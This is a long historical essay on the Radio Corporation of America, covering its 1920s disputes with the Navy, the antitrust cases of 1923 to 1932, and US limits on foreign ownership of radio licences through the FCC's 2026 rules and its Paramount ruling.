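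American Marconi had followed a similar strategy with its leased sets, and many of RCA's managers came from that company. Hooper complained to Young on December 11, 1920, that several people at RCA were determined to monopolise radio apparatus. Young answered a month later that Hooper expected too much too soon and asked for patience.

According to Howeth's summary, Hooper replied on January 17, 1921, with three complaints. He wanted RCA to sell tubes without restriction, and argued that tube sales and goodwill would make up for any ship business it lost. He objected that David Sarnoff and others planned a complete chain of coastal stations, paid for by a monopoly of ship equipment. He also said that RCA's staff had started telling the Navy what equipment it should have. Hooper wanted two strong companies to compete for ship traffic, and warned that RCA's policy would lead the Navy to withdraw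 from its agreements.

These letters were less of a reversal than they seem, because Hooper had told Young on December 2, 1920, that one organisation should operate radio for the time being, but that a combination in sales, manufacturing and engineering would harm the public. RCA was both a radio operator and part of such a combination. It could use its control of tubes to take ship traffic from companies it could not otherwise exclude, and Hooper had helped bring the patents together without asking for any guarantee that RCA would license them fairly.

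On April 25, 1921, the Navy warned General Electric and AT&T that their agreement might "take on the appearance of furthering a monopoly rather than breaking it". RCA responded by hinting that it would sue commercial users who put tubes in other companies' equipment. Its directors did not relax the policy until April 1922. Rival companies could then buy ship sets and lease shore transmitters of up to 2 kilowatts, but only for ship traffic. They also had to pay a percentage of their gross business as a royalty on the shore equipment. In August, RCA announced in its magazine that it was "responding to the call of humanitarianism". Howeth says that no competitor could have survived long on these terms, though he gives no royalty rates.

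The Independent Wireless Telegraph Company rejected the terms and bought tubes from de Forest, who had kept the right to sell to amateurs. RCA sued Independent in April 1923. The suit failed at first because a court held that de Forest, as the patent owner, would have to join it voluntarily, and he refused.

RCA had turned down the Navy's standard offer to trade licences, so the government could not get rights to RCA's patents that way either. The refusal hurt the Navy less than it might have, because its earlier agreement with International covered heterodyne reception and Armstrong's patents. But companies outside the pool did not have enough patents to make modern equipment legally, so the Navy could no longer buy it through ordinary competitive bidding.

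### The Westinghouse promise

Hooper's trust in Young broke down over Westinghouse. Young had asked him, probably in late 1920, whether he would rather see Westinghouse compete with RCA or join it. Hooper chose a merger because he thought there was too little international traffic for two companies. He set two conditions, real competition in sales to the government and official consultation before any final decision, and believed Young had agreed to both.

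In September 1921 Hooper read in the newspapers that the deal was done, and wrote to Young that the reports must be at least partly wrong. By November he knew they were true. He wrote in a memorandum that Young was an excellent man but "we must take his word for nothing". He also wanted a written commitment to protect the public from a monopoly of patents, ship service and equipment before the government gave RCA a monopoly of long-distance traffic.

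Young apologised, saying that RCA had signed while he was in Japan and that he had expected it to wait for his return. This is hard to accept in full, since he had signed a preliminary agreement himself on March 25, three months before the final contracts. But the Navy may have known more than Hooper did, because Admiral William Bullard, its representative at RCA's board meetings, probably heard about the negotiations there.

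### South America and China

RCA was also making agreements abroad that Hooper disliked. He wanted American stations in South America that were independent of European companies, a policy he called a Monroe Doctrine of radio. Young thought it was too late for that. French and German companies had concessions in Argentina, British Marconi was established in Brazil, and traffic was too light to support several stations in each country.

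In October 1921 RCA and the main British, French and German radio companies agreed to pool their South American rights. Each received a quarter interest and named two trustees. The chairman, an American unconnected with RCA, could break ties and veto decisions he considered unfair to a minority. The South American countries had no seats.

Howeth overstates RCA's power when he says that the veto gave it control, because the chairman was independent and a veto could stop a project but not start one. Howeth also says that Hooper and Bullard approved the plan, while Aitken quotes Hooper's objections to it. Both may be right about different stages. The Navy was certainly hostile by December 1923, when its acting secretary, Theodore Roosevelt Jr., told the State Department that the trusteeship was not "a bona fide American interest". The State and Commerce departments sided with RCA.

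A sharper dispute arose over China. In January 1921 the Federal Telegraph Company of California signed a contract with the Chinese government for one transpacific station and four for use within China. British, Japanese and Danish companies had earlier concessions that conflicted with it. The Navy returned Federal's patents so that the company could carry out the contract, and the State Department defended the company's rights. Young proposed instead that all the companies put their concessions into a trust with a Chinese chairman. If the government rejected this, he wanted RCA to own the American end of Federal's circuit.

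On December 12, 1921, he took the plan to Elihu Root, an American delegate to the naval disarmament conference in Washington. Root asked the Navy for a briefing. Hooper gave part of it on December 21 and, according to his own memorandum, told Root that "monopoly is a very bad thing" because it held back technical progress, fair prices and service to ships. He said RCA already had a strong monopoly everywhere but the Far East, and that Federal was its only possible competitor in long-distance radio.

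This went further than his letters of the year before, since he now wanted a second company to operate international stations. But he still proposed to divide the world between the two companies. Federal would have the Far East and the west coasts of the United States and South America, and RCA would have the rest. They would compete mainly in making and selling equipment, and much less in carrying messages.

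Young wrote to Navy Secretary Edwin Denby the next day. He argued that competing American stations were "in the interest of the foreigner and to the detriment of America", and that RCA's proper competitors were the cables. The reasoning was that in most countries a single government department or company handled international radio and could play two American companies off against each other. Hooper had used the same argument to justify a monopoly.

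The argument was reasonable for the Atlantic, where RCA competed with about seventeen cables, but weaker for the Pacific, which had only one. It did not justify withholding tubes from ships, because that involved no bargaining with foreign governments.

Young also complained that several departments dealt with radio, that their policies conflicted, and that Congress had put none of them in charge. Denby answered that President Theodore Roosevelt had given the Navy responsibility for radio policy in 1904. Young was closer to the truth, because the plan Roosevelt approved that year left the licensing of private companies to a civilian department.

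Root declined to take up the matter, and the dispute ended largely in RCA's favour. Federal was short of money, and China's government had become too unstable for a bond issue to pay for the stations. In September 1922 Federal and RCA formed a joint subsidiary, with RCA owning 70 percent. Hooper's one potential competitor to RCA had become its junior partner, but the two companies still could not get the stations built. In 1927 RCA settled for relaying messages to Hong Kong through the Philippines.

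Hooper wrote to Young on June 3, 1922, that RCA would have avoided public hostility if it had followed his advice on tubes, China and Westinghouse. He said his disillusion was "enough to make a sad old man out of a patriotic, enthusiastic lad". Young replied three days later, praising Hooper's part in founding RCA and conceding that "progress might have been made in other ways, and very likely more advantageously", but he offered no change of policy. Hooper was more generous in public, describing the exchange of licences with AT&T in a Radio Broadcast article that month as "distinctly in the best interests of the public service".

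### Radio Central

Meanwhile, RCA was succeeding at the work the Navy had wanted it for. Its international traffic rose from 7 million paid words in 1920 to 22.5 million in 1922. In 1923 it carried about 30 percent of the telegraph traffic across the Atlantic and half of that across the Pacific. In *Why America Leads in Radio* (1924), RCA took credit for a general reduction in transoceanic rates. The cable companies did lower their rate between New York and London, which had not changed for over thirty years. But RCA's own rate went up, and in April 1923 it and the cable companies all settled on 20 cents a word.

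RCA planned to centre its system on Radio Central at Rocky Point, Long Island. According to White's *Big Business and Radio (1915-1922)*, the station was to have ten Alexanderson alternators and twelve antennas, each about a mile and a half long, arranged like the spokes of a wheel. The transmitting site covered 7,000 acres, with another 2,000 for receivers at nearby Riverhead. Taussig wrote in *The Book of Radio* (1922) that all the radio wonders of the previous twenty-five years seemed to have been concentrated at Radio Central.

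RCA installed only two of the ten alternators. Engineers had believed that long-distance radio needed long waves, which required huge antennas and a great deal of power. Alexanderson compared long waves to ocean swells, which travel further than ripples. The 1912 Radio Act had confined amateurs to short waves because those waves seemed to have no commercial or military value. But in December 1921 American amateurs showed that short waves, which the upper atmosphere reflects back to earth, could also cover great distances. Vacuum tubes could easily produce short waves, unlike alternators.

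Shortwave stations cost much less to build, and there was room for far more of them. This undid much of the reasoning for founding RCA, which had depended on long wavelengths being scarce. The change took a few years, and Alexanderson did not anticipate it. According to IEEE's *RCA Radio Central*, he was still setting out the advantages of long waves in a 1923 paper.

### The broadcasting boom

Broadcasting changed RCA's business even faster. Sarnoff had proposed a home receiver, the "radio music box", to Young in January 1920 and predicted sales of a million sets in three years. In June RCA's technical committee gave him $2,000 to develop it. The money was available only because the coming agreement with AT&T had ended a project to design around de Forest's patents. General Electric's president thought broadcasting was frivolous, and Young and Nally still saw RCA as an overseas telegraph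 company.

The Navy had promoted RCA to control transoceanic telegraphy, but within three years of opening the company was earning more from home entertainment. Its receiver sales in 1922 came to $11 million. Its 22.5 million words of telegraph traffic would have brought in about $4 million at the transatlantic rate of 18 cents a word, and some of that went to its foreign partners. Americans bought about 100,000 receivers in 1922 and 550,000 in 1923.

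The patent agreements did not clearly divide the rights to broadcasting. AT&T believed it alone could make broadcast transmitters and charge for time on the air, while General Electric and RCA believed AT&T had no right to be in broadcasting at all. AT&T's two directors left RCA's board in June 1922, and by early 1923 AT&T had sold its RCA shares to the public. At the end of 1923 the two sides agreed to take the dispute to an arbitrator.

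RCA was also losing most of the receiver market, despite its patents. It had only 18 percent of the roughly $60 million that Americans spent on receivers in 1922, and about 200 independent manufacturers had most of the rest. RCA had to order from two parent companies and was slow to respond to customers, while small firms could change their designs quickly. Seventeen of the independent manufacturers had licences that Armstrong had granted before he sold his patents to Westinghouse.

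RCA tried to use its control of tubes against these manufacturers, as it had against its rivals in ship radio. It pressed its distributors not to sell tubes for use in other makers' receivers, and dropped those who ordered tubes but not RCA sets. In May 1923 it sued A. H. Grebe, one of Armstrong's licensees, arguing that a receiver sold without tubes but designed to use them infringed its tube patents. By then the Federal Trade Commission was investigating RCA at Congress's request.

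## The antitrust cases against RCA, 1923 to 1932

The Federal Trade Commission finished its investigation of the radio industry on December 1, 1923, nine months after the House of Representatives asked for it. The annual report of the Federal Trade Commission (1924), which misprints the date of the House's request as March 1924, summarises the findings. RCA had cross-licensing agreements with the companies that owned practically every important radio patent. Its traffic agreements with British Marconi and the governments of eight countries, including Germany, France, Japan and China, also gave it a monopoly of international radio communication.

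Such agreements had already made it hard for Westinghouse to find partners in Europe. Radio Broadcast concluded that practically no foreign message could reach the United States by radio except through RCA.

RCA was less secure at home. The pool controlled about 2,000 patents, but the Fleming patent had expired, and several firms now sold tubes to the public. RCA also had six competitors in ship-to-shore traffic, according to Time's *A Radio Monopoly?*. The Commission saw a greater danger in RCA's suit against A. H. Grebe and similar manufacturers, who sold receivers without tubes. It warned that a victory for RCA would "prevent all competition in the sale of complete sets". It left the House to decide whether RCA had broken the antitrust laws.

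### The complaint of 1924

In January 1924, without waiting for the House, the Commission issued a complaint accusing RCA, General Electric, AT&T, Westinghouse, United Fruit and three related companies of "restraining competition and creating a monopoly" in radio equipment, communication and broadcasting. Time's *Radio Monopoly?* reported that the complaint also accused them of trying to keep control of the industry after their existing patents expired. The companies' agreements gave some basis for this charge because they also covered future inventions. Radio Age pointed out that almost any new radio invention would compete with something the companies already had. By agreeing in advance to share new inventions, the companies avoided that competition among themselves.

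Gerard Swope, by then president of General Electric, answered the charges in a statement printed in *A Short History of Radio*. He said that his company had taken the lead in founding RCA to free American radio from foreign domination, and that the patent agreements were meant to make RCA an efficient transoceanic service. He argued that the government had known all about the agreements, since its representative had sat on RCA's board and company officials had described them in detail to a congressional committee. He added that the Commission's own report had expressed no adverse opinion.

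Much of this was true, but it did not answer the complaint. The government's representative, Admiral Bullard, had no vote, and the Navy had warned General Electric and AT&T in 1921 that their agreement might look like a monopoly. The report contained no adverse opinion because the Commission had left the legal question to the House. Swope was also defending a transoceanic telegraph service, but most of RCA's revenue now came from sales of receivers and other equipment, which reached about $50 million in 1924, according to the FCC.

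RCA drew the distinction more carefully in its pamphlet of April 1924. It argued that "subsidized control of radio abroad" required a unified American system for transoceanic traffic, but that competition in making and selling sets was keen and growing. This was a better defence, though RCA was then suing some of the competing firms. It continued to invoke its origins for years, and around 1928 Radio Broadcast described it as claiming "with injured innocence, that it was born out of patriotic motives".

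RCA had no legal exemption to support these appeals. Josephus Daniels had never signed the Navy's contract, and even a signed contract could not have suspended the antitrust laws, because only Congress could change them.

### Licences for competitors

The Commission had 264 complaints pending in June 1924 and too little money and staff to deal with them quickly. The radio case took almost five years. In 1926, while the case was pending, RCA bought AT&T's New York station, WEAF, and formed the National Broadcasting Company (NBC), which took over AT&T's network. AT&T also gave up its claim to the exclusive right to make broadcast transmitters.

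In 1927 RCA began licensing competing manufacturers on a large scale instead of trying to drive them out. The licences covered tuned radio-frequency receivers, which amplify a signal in several stages, each tuned to the station. RCA kept for itself the superheterodyne, a more advanced receiver that shifts every signal to one fixed frequency, where it is easier to amplify.

Judge Morris (1928) quoted the licence terms in *Lord v. Radio Corporation of America*. A manufacturer could use all the relevant patents that RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse were able to license, but could not transfer the licence. It could make sets only at a named factory, unless RCA agreed otherwise, and sell them only in the United States and its territories. The royalty was 7.5 percent of sales, with a minimum of $100,000 a year, so companies with annual sales below about $1.33 million paid a higher effective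 rate or did without a licence.

By February 1928, 25 set makers had signed license agreements with RCA. The *Annual Report of the Directors of Radio Corporation of America* (1929) shows that royalties rose from $52,000 in 1926 to $6.4 million in 1928. Transoceanic messages brought in only $4.6 million in 1928.

### The tube clause

Clause 9 of the licence required manufacturers to buy from RCA all the tubes needed to make a new set work. By then the basic tube patents had expired and anyone could make a tube, but RCA still had patents on the circuits. RCA used those patents, through the clause, to win customers for its tubes. The clause also helped RCA sell replacements, because people usually replaced a burnt-out tube with one of the same make.

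Independent tube makers lost many of their best potential customers. Arthur Lord, the court-appointed receiver of Lee de Forest's company, said the company's distributors had fallen in number from 166 to 12 in a year, according to the newspaper report *Trust "Tyranny"*. He and other tube makers sued RCA in federal court in Delaware.

Their strongest argument rested on section 3 of the Clayton Act of 1914. That section prohibits selling goods on condition that the buyer not deal in a competitor's goods, if the condition may substantially reduce competition or tend to create a monopoly. It applies to goods "whether patented or unpatented".

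RCA had several answers:

- The agreement was a patent licence, and the tube clause was only one of its conditions, so it was not a contract for the sale of goods.
- The clause did not ban other companies' tubes. Manufacturers could use them as replacements, or in sets that RCA's patents did not cover.
- The owner of a patent on a circuit could insist on supplying any part of it, even a part that was itself free of patents.
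- RCA could have refused to license the circuits at all, so it already had a lawful monopoly of tubes for those sets. The clause therefore took away no competition.

Morris rejected all of this on February 6, 1928, and granted a preliminary injunction. He relied mainly on a 1922 Supreme Court decision against the United Shoe Machinery Company, which had used leases on patented machines to keep out competitors' machines. He found the manufacturers' freedom to use other tubes worthless in practice, because the licences covered so many patents that no manufacturer could be sure a set fell outside them. Buying RCA's tubes for every set was safer than risking a lawsuit.

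The appeals court upheld the injunction two to one on September 11, 1928. Judge Davis (1928), in *Radio Corporation v. Lord*, reasoned that if RCA could control an old tube by including it in a newly patented circuit, it could extend an expired patent for another 17 years. Judge Buffington dissented because he thought that a patent owner could choose the parts for a patented product, and that Congress had meant to stop restrictions on products after their sale.

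Buffington's distinction was coherent, but it would have let companies easily avoid the Clayton Act by putting a restriction into a manufacturing licence instead of a sales contract. Davis's ruling was sounder, although he mistakenly wrote that RCA had between 70 and 95 percent of the tube business. Morris's written opinion gives those figures as the two sides' estimates of the share of the country's receivers that RCA and its licensees made together.

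### The Commission drops its complaint

The Federal Trade Commission dismissed its own case on December 19, 1928. RCA told its stockholders that after "more than seven years" of examination the Commission had "found nothing of which to complain", though the House had asked for the inquiry less than six years before the dismissal.

RCA also read too much into the dismissal. The Commission said in its 1924 report that it seldom gave reasons for dismissing a complaint, and that it had dropped cases because of court decisions or because a company had stopped the practice in question. In RCA's case, the appeals court had ruled against the tube clause in September, and RCA had suspended the clause around July. The dismissal ended the Commission's case but did not prevent the Justice Department from bringing one.

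### RCA's station licences at risk

RCA's lawyers returned to Morris's court with sales figures that seemed to help them. The table in *Lord v. Radio Corporation of America* (Morris, 1929) shows that the independents' share of tube sales had risen while the clause was in force.

| | Independents' tubes | RCA's tubes | Independents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1926 to June 1927, before the clause | 11.6 million | 21.5 million | 35% |
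| July 1927 to June 1928, with the clause | 14.7 million | 22.9 million | 39% |
| July to December 1928, after the clause | 22.4 million | 23.7 million | 49% |

Morris gave the increase little weight. The clause had lasted only a year, and in that year the industry was moving from battery sets to sets that ran on household current, and some independents had sold tubes below cost to survive. The last row also weakens RCA's argument, because the independents gained much more after the clause ended than while it was in force. But RCA also began licensing tube makers in 1928, so the figures don't isolate the clause's effect.

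Morris made the injunction permanent in November 1929, and the appeals court agreed in February 1931. Buffington (1931), who had dissented earlier, wrote the court's opinion in *Radio Corporation of America v. De Forest Radio Co*. He accepted the court's earlier ruling and wrote that the clause's purpose "was to effect a monopoly". In April the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

That sentence endangered RCA's whole radio business. Section 13 of the Radio Act of 1927 required the Federal Radio Commission, the new licensing agency, to refuse licences to any company that a federal court had "finally adjudged guilty" of monopolising radio communication through control of equipment. The agency summoned RCA to show why it should not lose its licences on July 15, 1931. Time's *RPA v. RCA* reported that 1,403 licences were at stake, including 1,122 for ship-to-shore service and 113 for communication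 between fixed points.

RCA's managers argued that the country could not do without the company. The overseas subsidiary said that countries "like Russia and Mexico" would take its wavelengths and virtually force the United States out of international wireless. The marine subsidiary warned of danger to life at sea. Merlin Aylesworth, NBC's president, said that the network had just earned its first "small profit" and that losing its licences would ruin it. But according to FCC figures, NBC had made money every year since 1928 and earned $2.2 million before tax in 1930.

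Oswald Schuette, who led an association of independent manufacturers, demanded the maximum penalty. Congressman Frank Reid of Illinois compared RCA's case to Al Capone's, saying that Capone also claimed to bring happiness to the fireside and comfort to ships at sea, but the government had not accepted this as permission to break the law. Time reported that observers expected the agency to refuse at least one licence so that the Supreme Court could settle the question.

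RCA's better legal argument came from its chief attorney, Louis Titus, who said that Congress had meant to punish criminal violations of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, and not civil violations of the Clayton Act. The word "guilty" gave him some support. The tube case also concerned parts for home receivers, which is not obviously the same as a monopoly of radio communication. But the penalty was probably too severe to use, because it would have shut down much of the country's ship and overseas service to punish a clause that RCA had abandoned three years earlier. RCA kept its stations, and in 1941 the FCC still listed all seven that NBC had defended at the hearing as NBC stations.

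### The suit of 1930

The Justice Department had opened a much broader case in May 1930. It sued RCA, General Electric, Westinghouse, AT&T, Western Electric, General Motors and several subsidiaries under the Sherman and Clayton Acts. At that time RCA had licensed 34 set makers and 14 tube makers, according to Time.

The suit attacked both the agreements that had created the patent pool and a more recent deal. On January 1, 1930, General Electric and Westinghouse agreed to transfer factories, equipment and exclusive patent rights to RCA for a large block of its shares. RCA could now make receivers as well as sell them, but it remained closely tied to the two manufacturers. RCA's *Annual Report 1930* lists Owen Young as chairman of its executive committee, with Swope and Andrew Robertson of Westinghouse among the members. By 1932 the two manufacturers held 51 percent of RCA, according to Time's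 *Big Pool Punned*.

The companies settled on November 21, 1932, rather than face a long trial, though they insisted that they had broken no law. U.S. District Court, D. Delaware's *United States v. Radio Corporation of America et al* (1932) contains the consent decree. The court heard no evidence and made no finding on whether the companies had violated the antitrust laws. It dismissed AT&T, Western Electric and General Motors from the case the same day. For the rest, these were the main terms:

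- General Electric and Westinghouse had to give about half of their RCA common shares to their own stockholders within three months, and dispose of their remaining shares within three years.
- They could not sell more than 150,000 common shares to any one buyer.
- Their officers, directors and employees had to leave RCA's boards and committees within ten days. Young and Robertson could stay for up to five months.
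- The companies could no longer treat any patent licence as exclusive under eight agreements made between 1919 and 1930, or use those agreements to keep each other out of any business.
- They could not make new agreements dividing up fields or territories in violation of the antitrust laws.

The decree also barred the manufacturers from voting the RCA shares they still owned. In elections of directors and other ordinary business, they had to give their votes to RCA's executive committee if it asked for them. Once the manufacturers' representatives had left, RCA's own managers could therefore use the largest block of votes to choose the board.

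The decree was much more lenient on RCA's foreign agreements, leaving them in force and giving the companies two and a half years to renegotiate them before a possible trial. These agreements were the basis of the monopoly that the Federal Trade Commission had found in international communication. They were also closest to RCA's original purpose, but the decree does not give that as a reason for treating them separately.

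General Electric distributed one RCA share for every six of its own common shares (Heinl Radio Business Letter, *General Electric Gives Up RCA Stock*, 1932), so at first many of the same people owned both companies. An RCA stockholder, the Torquay Corporation, objected that General Electric and Westinghouse were giving away 7.5 million shares for which RCA had never received fair value. In *United States v. Radio Corp. of America* (1933), Judge Nields refused to let Torquay reopen the decree but said it could sue separately.

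Neither the decree nor the published opinions in the tube case mention the Navy's part in founding RCA. The judges in that case treated RCA as an ordinary company with a large collection of patents. The settlement came thirteen days after the election of Franklin Roosevelt, who as acting Navy secretary in 1919 had been ready to sign the contract with General Electric. Time wrote that the settlement made Young more available for Roosevelt's cabinet because he would no longer have to testify at the trial.

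### What RCA kept

RCA came out of the case stronger. It could now make tubes, transmitters and electronic equipment for uses other than radio, which the old agreements had reserved for other companies. General Electric and Westinghouse cancelled $8.9 million of the $17.9 million that RCA owed them, and General Electric bought RCA's Manhattan office building for $4.7 million.

RCA also kept the patent business and became the sole agent for licensing the group's patents, which Time counted at about 4,000 in 1931. General Electric and Westinghouse now had to pay for the patents they used on the same terms as outsiders. Manufacturers still dealt with RCA, but since the suit began the royalty had fallen from 7.5 to 5 percent and the minimum from $100,000 to $10,000. A company could now reach the minimum with sales of $200,000. The decree itself did not limit royalties or require RCA to license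 anyone.

The decree let RCA keep NBC, which grew from 85 stations at the end of 1932, about 14 percent of all licensed broadcasting stations, to 214 at the end of 1940, nearly 26 percent. Most were independently owned stations that carried its programmes. In the same month as the decree, NBC signed contracts to run the programmes of five stations owned by General Electric and Westinghouse, including KDKA. The companies did not ask the government's permission, and they cancelled the contracts only after the FCC questioned the stations' licences in 1940.

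In 1942 the Justice Department asked the court to cancel the settlement decree, arguing that it no longer served the public interest. RCA and the other defendants opposed this because the decree protected them from a new suit over the same issues. Judge Maris (1942), in *United States v. Radio Corporation of America*, agreed with them. The Attorney General had accepted less than the government originally asked for, and his successors could not reopen the settlement without proof that circumstances had changed.

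Judge Latchum ended the decree on October 1, 1985, at RCA's request and with the government's consent (*United States v. Radio Corp. of America, et al*, 1985). General Electric agreed to buy RCA that December.

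## Limits on foreign ownership of radio, 1912 to 2026

RCA's articles of incorporation limited foreigners to 20 percent of its votes. Other American radio companies could have any number of foreign shareholders until 1927, when Congress put a similar limit into law.

### Incorporation as the test

The Radio Act of 1912 reserved licences for American citizens and for companies incorporated in the United States, including its territories and Puerto Rico. It set no conditions on a company's shareholders, directors or officers. American Marconi qualified because it was a New Jersey corporation, even though British investors owned most of its shares.

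The Alexander bill of January 1917 would have limited alien ownership of an operating company's stock, to a percentage Howeth does not give, and barred aliens from serving as officers. Howeth says that Edward Nally of American Marconi had ignored this clause when the Department of Commerce discussed the draft, because he did not want to reveal how much of the company foreigners owned. During the war the US Shipping Board demanded an affidavit that Americans owned more than half of the stock, and the company could not provide one. If American Marconi's share list in 1917 resembled the one of 1919, any limit on alien ownership below about 59 percent would have disqualified the company.

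### Section 12 of the Radio Act of 1927

Section 12 barred aliens, foreign governments and foreign corporations from holding licences. It also barred any company that had an alien as an officer or director, or in which "more than one-fifth of the capital stock may be voted by aliens". RCA's articles already set the same limit on stock voted by aliens and the same rule on directors, so RCA did not have to change anything, and its competitors now had to follow the same rules.

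The section left two large gaps. It counted only stock that aliens could vote, so they could own any amount of non-voting stock. It also covered only the company that held the licence, not its parent company.

The Navy Secretary wrote in 1932 that the Act resulted from foreign control of the cables and from espionage and propaganda through foreign-owned stations before and during the war. The first reason had stronger support, since nobody had published proof of espionage through stations such as Sayville.

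### The Navy's case against holding companies

The second gap mattered because of the International Telephone & Telegraph Corporation (ITT), a holding company with cable, telegraph and telephone businesses around the world. Its subsidiary Mackay Radio competed with RCA across the Atlantic and Pacific. Mackay complied with section 12 because its shareholder was an American corporation. ITT held no radio licences itself, so the Act did not restrict who owned or managed it.

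In March 1934 the Senate considered a bill to apply the one-fifth limit to both licensees and their parent companies. Stanford Hooper, by then a captain and the director of naval communications, testified at length at the hearings, which are recorded in the Senate Committee on Interstate Commerce's *Federal Communications Commission* (1934). He said that ITT had "circumvented the intent of the law". In his view, a parent company controlled everything its subsidiaries did.

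Hooper's main concern was secrecy in peacetime. The Navy wanted commercial stations to be able to switch to war service immediately, so it would have to train their staff beforehand and share parts of its war plans, secret call signs, codes, and instructions for deceiving an enemy by radio. Hooper argued that a director could obtain anything the company's president knew, so the Navy could not share secrets with a company that had even one foreigner on its board. For the same reason, the Navy Secretary had written in his 1932 letter that the power to take over stations in wartime was not enough.

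This was a good argument for restricting directors and senior staff, but a weaker one for restricting shareholders, since an ordinary investor has no right to see naval codes. Hooper said foreigners with a large percentage of the stock could gradually gain a powerful influence over a company, but he gave no example. Sosthenes Behn, ITT's president, testified that investors abroad held only 9.35 percent of its stock. Even that figure included residents of Puerto Rico and Americans living overseas. Hooper had better evidence about ITT's staff, quoting Behn's 1931 statement that a very large majority of the company's junior officials were not American.

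The Joint Board of the Army and Navy wanted stricter limits than the bill contained. In January 1934 it recommended that all directors of American communications companies, including holding companies, be citizens. It also wanted to limit foreigners to one fifth of the stock and give their shares no votes.

Behn said he could accept a limit of 20 or 25 percent but objected to how the bill would apply it. ITT had issued 6.6 million shares without restricting foreign buyers, and it knew only the registered owners, who might have sold their certificates on. The bill also counted stock that "may be owned" by aliens, so a company could lose its licences because foreigners might hold too much of its stock. Behn imagined a group buying ITT stock and someone then claiming that foreigners held more than 20 percent, which would cancel all of the company's licences.

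Clarence Dill, the committee's chairman, suggested counting only registered owners. Senator Wallace White of Maine, who thought the section looked like "nationalism run wild", pointed out that a registered owner might hold shares for someone else. Dill could see no other practical test. He also called the holding company "a device set up to dodge the law". That was unfair to ITT, which was founded in 1920, seven years before the law was passed.

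### Section 310 of the Communications Act of 1934

Congress passed the Communications Act in June 1934 and created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to administer it. Section 310 had separate tests for the company holding the licence and for its parent.

A licensee could have no alien officers or directors, and aliens could not own or vote more than one fifth of its stock. If the licensee was "directly or indirectly controlled by any other corporation", that parent could have no alien officers, and aliens could not make up more than one fourth of its directors or own or vote more than one fourth of its stock. When a parent broke these limits, the FCC could refuse or revoke the licence only if it found that doing so would serve the public interest.

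Behn got most of what he wanted. The limit on foreign ownership of parent companies was 25 percent, the figure he had proposed, and it applied to stock "owned of record", as Dill had suggested. Companies had until June 1935 to comply, and the FCC had discretion. The Navy got a test for holding companies and kept the ban on foreign directors of licensees, which the bill would have relaxed. It did not get all-American boards for parent companies or a ban on foreign votes.

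The Act also counted shares that foreigners owned but could not vote. This closed the first gap in the 1927 law, at least for shares registered in a foreigner's name.

### A holding company with 30 percent foreign shareholders

Suppose an American holding company owns all of a radio licensee, and foreigners own 30 percent of the holding company. All the officers and directors are American, and every share carries one vote. The table compares this case with one where the foreigners own 30 percent of the licensee directly.

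| Rule | Foreigners own 30% of the parent | Foreigners own 30% of the licensee |
|---|---|---|
| Radio Act of 1912 | Can hold a licence | Can hold a licence |
| RCA's articles, 1919 | No restriction, read literally | Foreigners can vote only 20% of the stock |
| Radio Act of 1927 | Can hold a licence | Cannot hold a licence |
| Senate bill, March 1934 | Cannot hold a licence | Cannot hold a licence |
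| Communications Act of 1934 | Can hold a licence unless the FCC finds that refusal serves the public interest | Cannot hold a licence |

The table's entry for RCA's articles treats RCA as the licensee. If an American parent had held all its shares, RCA itself would have had no foreign shareholders. The result was the same under the 1927 Act, because the American parent cast every vote in the licensee.

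Under the 1934 Act, the licensee passes the direct test because foreigners own none of its shares. Its parent exceeds the one-fourth limit, so the outcome depends on the FCC. If foreigners owned 22 percent of the parent instead, the Senate bill would still have barred the licence, but the Act would have allowed it without an FCC finding.

### From a limit to a case-by-case review

In 1974 Congress confined the percentage limits to broadcasters, common carriers such as telephone companies, and certain aeronautical stations. Foreign governments still cannot hold any radio licence directly. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 removed the restrictions on foreign officers and directors of licensees and their parent companies. The 25 percent limit dates from 1934, although the UCSD MacroLab's *Foreign Ownership & the FCC* attributes it to the 1996 Act.

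The 1996 change reversed the Navy's priorities. A foreigner can now run an American broadcaster and attend its board meetings, while a foreigner with a large nonvoting stake may need the FCC's permission.

In practice the FCC has also reversed the default for parent companies. The statute lets it refuse a licence when refusal would serve the public interest. According to Akin Gump's *New FCC Rules Codify Foreign Ownership Requirements for Section 310(b) Licensees*, the FCC now prohibits foreign holdings above 25 percent unless it finds that they would serve the public interest, so a company has to seek approval first.

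The FCC often lets companies exceed the limits on foreign ownership. In 1995 it let Fox keep its television stations although News Corporation, then an Australian company, had supplied nearly all the equity in the stations' parent company. In 2001 it let Deutsche Telekom, which the German government partly owned, buy the mobile phone company that became T-Mobile US. The FCC was generally more cautious about broadcasters because they choose what to put on the air, but in 2013 it said it would consider their requests individually too. Some requests are modest. A notice from the FCC (2026) describes one from the radio broadcaster Connoisseur Media's parent company, whose investors included a British citizen.

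A much larger request came from Paramount, which owns CBS and was trying to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN. State investment funds from Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had reportedly committed $24 billion. *FCC grants Paramount's indirect ownership request for Gulf funds* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the funds expected to own nearly half of the combined company's equity. A letter from Representative Sam Liccardo (2026) gives more precise figures from Paramount's petition, under which foreigners would hold 49.5 percent, including 38.5 percent held by the three funds.

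On September 17, 2026, FCC staff approved foreign equity of up to 100 percent, to allow for future investment, but gave the funds no voting stakes. David Brown, the official responsible, said more capital would strengthen broadcasting and accepted Paramount's assurance that the investors would have no influence over its stations. Anna Gomez, the only Democratic commissioner, had wanted the full Commission to vote. She argued that an investment of this size "secures influence over what gets said and made". Antitrust suits were still holding up the merger.

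Although critics called the approval unprecedented, foreigners had supplied most of a broadcaster's equity before, in the Fox case. That investor, however, was a private media company and not a group of governments. Gomez's concern is reasonable even if the investors cannot vote, because a company that may need more money has a reason to keep its largest investors happy. Foreign investors in AI companies can raise the same concern. The issue would not have come up under the 1927 Act, which covered neither non-voting stock nor parent companies.

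### The 2026 rules on measuring foreign ownership

In January 2026 the FCC adopted new rules for these reviews, and the rules took effect on May 11. The FCC's *Review of Foreign Ownership Policies* (2026) defines the parent in a chain of owners as the first controlling American company above the licensee that does not itself hold a licence subject to the limits. Some applicants had instead measured foreign ownership at a company higher in the chain, where foreign money first entered.

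The rules also clarify how the FCC treats investors in partnerships. Suppose a foreign investor puts up 5 percent of the money in a partnership that holds 40 percent of the parent's votes. If the partnership agreement keeps the investor out of management in the way the FCC requires, the FCC counts the investor as holding votes in proportion to its money, or 2 percent of the parent's votes. Otherwise, the FCC counts it as holding the full 40 percent. The FCC treats the resulting figure as a measure of possible influence, not as proof of control.

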